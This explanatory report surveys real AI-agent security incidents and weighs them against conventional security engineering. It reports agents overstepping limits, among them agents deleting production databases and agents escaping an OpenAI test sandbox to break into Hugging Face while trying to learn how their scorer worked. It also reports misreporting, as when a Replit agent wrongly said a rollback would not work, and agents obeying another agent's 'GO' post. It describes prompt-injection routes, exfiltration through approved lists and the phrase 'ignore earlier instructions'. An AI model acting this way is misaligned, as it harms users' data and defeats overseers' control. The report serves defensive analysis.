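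### Harmless steps that leak together

Some companies let a coding agent respond to strangers without supervision. When someone proposes a code change or reports a bug on a public project, the agent reads the text, runs commands and posts a reply. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked such agents on the public projects of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes his findings from July 2026.

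In Anthropic's case, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and the command's output was public by default. Each decision made sense on its own, but together they let a stranger ask for a secret in a bug report and read it in the reply.

The agent needed to run commands and post replies, so removing either permission would have ended the service. Its commands didn't need access to secrets, though, and blocking that access would have been an ordinary use of least privilege that closed this attack route. An agent usually needs at least one key to contact its model, but a separate program can hold that key and add it to each request. The setup also violates Meta's Rule of Two, since it combines untrusted text, private data and a way to publish.

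Anthropic patched each vulnerability and paid Meged for each report, but he learned from each patch where the boundary now lay and where to look next. He says Anthropic runs dozens of checks in that pipeline, and he doesn't call the fixes lazy. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without contacting a server of his own, writing anything or leaving a log entry.

SC Media describes a later-reported flaw in Claude Code, in which the agent encoded data into its requests to an attacker's repository on Hugging Face. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent's tool for fetching web pages had the whole site on its approved list, so it opened any page there without asking, including pages that an attacker controlled. The name-lookup leak also came from an over-broad approved list, which Anthropic corrected in June 2025 with version 1.0.4. The Hugging Face flaw affected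 versions 0.2.54 to 2.1.163, so it was already in the product by then and remained for many versions afterwards.

In Google's Gemini CLI, a restriction the operator had configured didn't apply when the command ran. This plain failure of complete mediation received a severity score of 10 out of 10. OpenAI's Codex ran in a sandbox that protected a list of file paths, but when several stages of a job shared a workspace, one stage could leave material there that the next loaded as trusted.

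Meged wants harnesses to check trust again at the point of use. A command that only reads a file is harmless until another component publishes its output, so the publishing component has to check what it is about to release. Both ideas are old. Complete mediation covers the repeated check, and information-flow control covers where the output may go. But information-flow control brings back the problem of labels that spread through everything a model reads.

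### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can ask each other for help. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorts support tickets into categories and one that can read, create and change records. The attacker in his test was a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

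The attacker created a ticket containing instructions to copy the text of a forbidden ticket into it, using other agents if necessary. When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it recruited the second agent, which copied the text. The attacker then read the stolen text in their own ticket. The data never left the company's system, so a list of approved internet addresses would not have stopped the theft. In other tests, planted text led the agents to give the attacker an administrator's role or to email records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

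Checking each agent against its user's rights wouldn't have stopped the copy either, because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started them, and who could read both tickets. Siu and colleagues' definition of a confused deputy doesn't cover this case.

Scoping does help in this case, because an agent that only sorts tickets doesn't need to recruit one that edits records. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other, often without the customer realising. Costello recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task requires. He concedes that this doesn't remove the risk, because a hijacked agent can still do whatever its own team can. For example, a team that updates records in response to tickets would remain exposed.

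For sensitive tools, he recommends that a person review each action. This brings back the weaknesses of user approval, and it means the agents can no longer run unattended, which is much of their appeal. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, but neither of these measures requires it.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The defaults can therefore remain in place for any customer that does not change them.

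### Ordinary faults, or a boundary that keeps moving

These cases offer plenty of support for the conventional view. In jmason.ie's short post *Claude Code* (2025), a software engineer calls the name-lookup leak a "good ol' exfiltration-via-DNS attack" and looks forward to AI developers no longer reinventing classic exploits. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the ServiceNow attack "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. Meged, too, says that prompt injection is only the delivery mechanism in his attacks and that the vulnerabilities are in the harness.

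The fixes fit this reading. Microsoft's filter, Anthropic's proxy and Costello's separate teams all work outside the model, and none of them required making the model harder to fool. Following Thacker's advice to look for the specific flaw behind an injection would have led to each fix.

The opposing reading is based on the attacks that followed the repairs. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier Copilot attack, in which a planted email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024, but by January 2025 Aim could get data out of Copilot through an image, without a click. Data could also leave one product through Anthropic's own address in October, and another in January. In a short post, Willison (2025) describes Aim's attack, known as EchoLeak, as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. That fits both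 readings, because the fault is familiar and vendors have often repeated it.

Browser makers have also been patching for decades, so repeated patching doesn't by itself make agents a special case. But an attacker has to find another programming error to break into a patched browser, whereas the model in a patched agent can usually still be fooled, so the attacker needs only another way to get the data out. Every new tool, approved site or display format may provide one.

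How much this matters depends on the agent. Engineers can list and check every route by which data can leave an agent that sorts invoices. They can't make a complete list for a general assistant whose owner keeps connecting it to new services. The faults were ordinary in both kinds of agent, but no one can say with much confidence that the repairs to the general assistant are finished.

### Why no attack rate follows

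Researchers choose which products to attack, and they publish the attacks that work. Nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many products resisted them. The reports don't give success rates for individual attacks either. Rehberger, for example, doesn't say how many times he tried his upload through Anthropic's address. It worked on the first try, then failed for a long time because Claude refused the planted instructions, then worked again after he mixed them with harmless code.

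The cases are also demonstrations, so they don't show how much data criminals have stolen. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, while Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of exploitation. The second statement is weaker because an attack could have happened without being recorded.

Published cases probably overstate the share of problems that a patch can fix. Meged observes that a bounty, the reward a vendor pays for a report, covers one specific bug. A secret sent to an outside server is an obvious bug to report, but a researcher who shows that an email assistant forwarded a convincing fake invoice to the right colleague may be told, as Costello was, that the product worked as intended. In theory, this kind of misuse, within permissions the task needs, is the largest risk left after good scoping, and bug reports are a poor source of evidence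 about it.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In a study published in April 2026, Google researchers looked for real attempts to attack AI agents in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They first searched for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

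Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote such phrases. Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Still others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

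A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data, and several contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed. Most of the malicious text seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. The researchers found no significant use of the advanced techniques from security research published in 2025.

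Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. If that growth continued for a year, the number would roughly triple (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be only a few pages. The study also counts planted texts, not how many agents obeyed them. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

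The search could easily miss more sophisticated attacks. It excluded most social media and pages behind a login, and it started from known phrases, so it could overlook attacks worded like ordinary messages. The EchoLeak email, for example, got past Microsoft's classifier by reading like a message to a person. Most of the attacks described above also arrived by other means, such as an email, a support ticket or a proposed code change. The study is good evidence that crude attempts are common enough to find on the open web, but weak evidence about what attackers send directly to a company's agents.

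## Reports of harm by agents that no outsider attacked

An agent can also do serious harm when nobody has planted malicious text for it to read. Sometimes it makes a mistake with access it already has, such as deleting the wrong database. Backups and delayed deletion deal well with such mistakes. An agent breaking out of its sandbox is more troubling for the view that conventional security engineering is enough, because that view depends on the sandbox containing the agent.

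### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, he explains that he had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating them all again.

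Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. According to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he also told it not to touch production, the live system that students use. He then copied over an archive containing the old state file. Grigorev didn't notice that Claude unpacked the archive over the new state file. Claude suggested removing the duplicates with a single command, `terraform destroy`. He thought this made sense and let Claude run it.

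The state file now described the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Claude Code was running with permission prompts off. But Grigorev knew about the command and accepted it, so a prompt showing only the command would probably have made no difference. Amazon still had a copy that he couldn't see in his account, and restored it 24 hours later.

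Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the cleanup could reach the course database because Grigorev had put both sites in one Terraform setup. He did so to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental companies. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

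The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware and Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so the three months of data he describes as missing were lost only temporarily.

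Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

### Why a permission can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one

With the first state file, `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates, as Grigorev wanted, but it ran with the second and removed the course platform. The user, tool and command were the same in both cases, so a rule based only on those three has to allow both deletions or refuse both.

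A more specific rule can protect a particular database. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in Amazon's cloud, which would have stopped this command from deleting the database. But owners sometimes want to delete a live database, and because the rule can't take their intent into account, they have to remove the protection first. Grigorev notes that a command can remove it, and an agent with his full credentials could presumably run that command too.

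Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower permissions were available to PocketOS. Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that a customer could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from the production database, but Crane may have needed the token to manage production addresses. The three kinds of token that Abdelwahab describes for a customer's own use differ in where they work but allow the same operations, so a production token could probably still have deleted the volume.

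Crane is right to want tokens that customers can limit by operation. Managing web addresses never requires deleting storage, so ordinary least privilege would have prevented this loss without any improvement in the model. Least privilege would help less with an agent whose job includes deleting old systems.

Blocking particular commands is less reliable. In the interview, Grigorev retells a story from social media about a coding agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it supports his conclusion that an agent working on a test system should have no way to reach production.

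### Making mistakes reversible

Several old measures would have prevented these losses or made them minor.

| Measure | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate test system | A separate cloud account for the new site would have kept the agent away from the course database | A test system existed, but the token also worked on production |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Grigorev could have restored the data himself | Crane would have lost only changes since the last backup |
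| Delayed deletion | Grigorev could have cancelled it that night | Crane could have cancelled it within minutes |

Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to carry out a deletion that a customer requested on its website, but it carried out deletion requests from programs, including agents, immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups.

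With a delay, the owner only has to notice an unwanted deletion in time, so the system doesn't have to determine whether the owner wants it. Grigorev and Crane both noticed well within 48 hours. The delay requires some extra storage, and it keeps data for another two days even when someone has good reason to erase it.

Backups need testing as well. Grigorev had assumed that his would survive if the database was deleted. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control, and a program rebuilds the database from a backup every night and runs a query on it.

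An owner also shouldn't rely on the agent to say what data can be recovered. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production data and then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. In October Replit (2025) announced that it would keep deleted databases for seven days.

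None of these protections is new or specific to AI, so the deletions support the conventional view. But people don't always adopt them. Grigorev, for example, still uses one cloud account because he considers a second too much overhead for a person working alone.

Reversibility mainly protects stored data. The user of an email assistant can restore a deleted message from a backup, but can't take back a confidential message that the assistant sent to the wrong person. A 48-hour delay also doesn't help if an agent makes small errors in customer records and nobody notices for a month.

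### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to separate them from the internet and from each other. A shared service inside the boundary gave the agents more access than OpenAI had intended. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

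According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack.

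Tasks that may have been impossible were a major cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

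Some agents refused to take part. One objected that its task didn't cover Hugging Face's real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated the post as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't check OpenAI's own report or its planned repairs, so their work gives outside support to the figures for the agents' activity but not to OpenAI's claims about its safeguards.

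### What the disabled safeguards change

OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning didn't cover these tests either.

In a later test, OpenAI found that a product's harness and standing instructions could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for.

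The incident doesn't show how often ordinary products would behave this way. Most customers don't give agents hacking tasks that may be impossible, and some of these agents had far more time to reason than any product allows. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, took part in the attack, but it too ran with reduced safeguards.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent in 100 would break out without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them. If 20,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one breaks out is

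1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and once one had found a way out, it could tell the others.

The incident was a fair test of the sandbox's isolation despite the missing safeguards, because a sandbox for hacking tests has to contain a model whose safeguards are off.

### Whether a capable agent will always get out

Some critics of containment argue that a capable enough agent will find a fault in whatever confines it. The incident partly supports them, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software within a sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested and validated. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had compromised the shared service. Its first repairs blocked the routes it knew about, and it resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

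In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Fernandes and colleagues reply that OpenAI had not fully applied established principles, so the incident doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective.

It is hard to imagine an incident that could refute this reply. An agent can exceed its intended limits in three ways: its action avoids the reference monitor, a trusted component fails, or the policy permits something it shouldn't. Fernandes and colleagues could attribute these to incomplete mediation, a faulty trusted computing base and a bad policy, respectively. The claim that fully applied principles contain an agent is therefore true almost by definition. It can still help engineers find what to repair, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its next sandbox is to hold.

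Evidence could refute the practical claim that a competent company can apply the principles well enough, at a cost it will accept. To test this, the company would have to specify its boundary in advance and let outsiders inspect it before any agents ran. If agents repeatedly escaped from systems that had passed inspection, that would be strong evidence against containment. This incident is weaker evidence because OpenAI describes only its own validation, but it still counts somewhat against the claim, given OpenAI's resources.

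The critics' claim is just as hard to refute, because a sandbox that has held for years might fail against the next model. The incident also doesn't show that agents can get through every barrier. According to OpenAI's technical report, network controls blocked the agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, and it got out only through the shared service.

### What full application demands of a shared service

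The shared service supplied software packages to many agents. A service that agents can reach and that can itself reach the internet is part of the security boundary, so every function agents can use has to withstand a hostile agent. Fernandes and colleagues want the trusted parts of a system to be small and built for one purpose, but a commercial package service is large and has many functions. They concede that containment is especially hard to build and check when it depends on such services.

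Full application probably means replacing a service like this instead of configuring it more carefully. A company could give each agent its own read-only collection of approved packages, with no connection to anything else. The agent couldn't install a package nobody had anticipated, so some tasks would fail.

OpenAI has done much of this. It removed the package service from the affected environment and is putting high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that one failure shouldn't be enough for an escape. But some workflows still need material from the web. OpenAI lets them use a shared service that stores copies of web pages, and that service now has to meet the same standard.

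OpenAI takes a position between the two sides. It says least privilege and isolation remain vital but that no single control is fully reliable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models' pursuit of the goals their developers intended) as of security. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop when a task is impossible.

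People at OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents after the isolation failed. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Stopping the test and investigating fully would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
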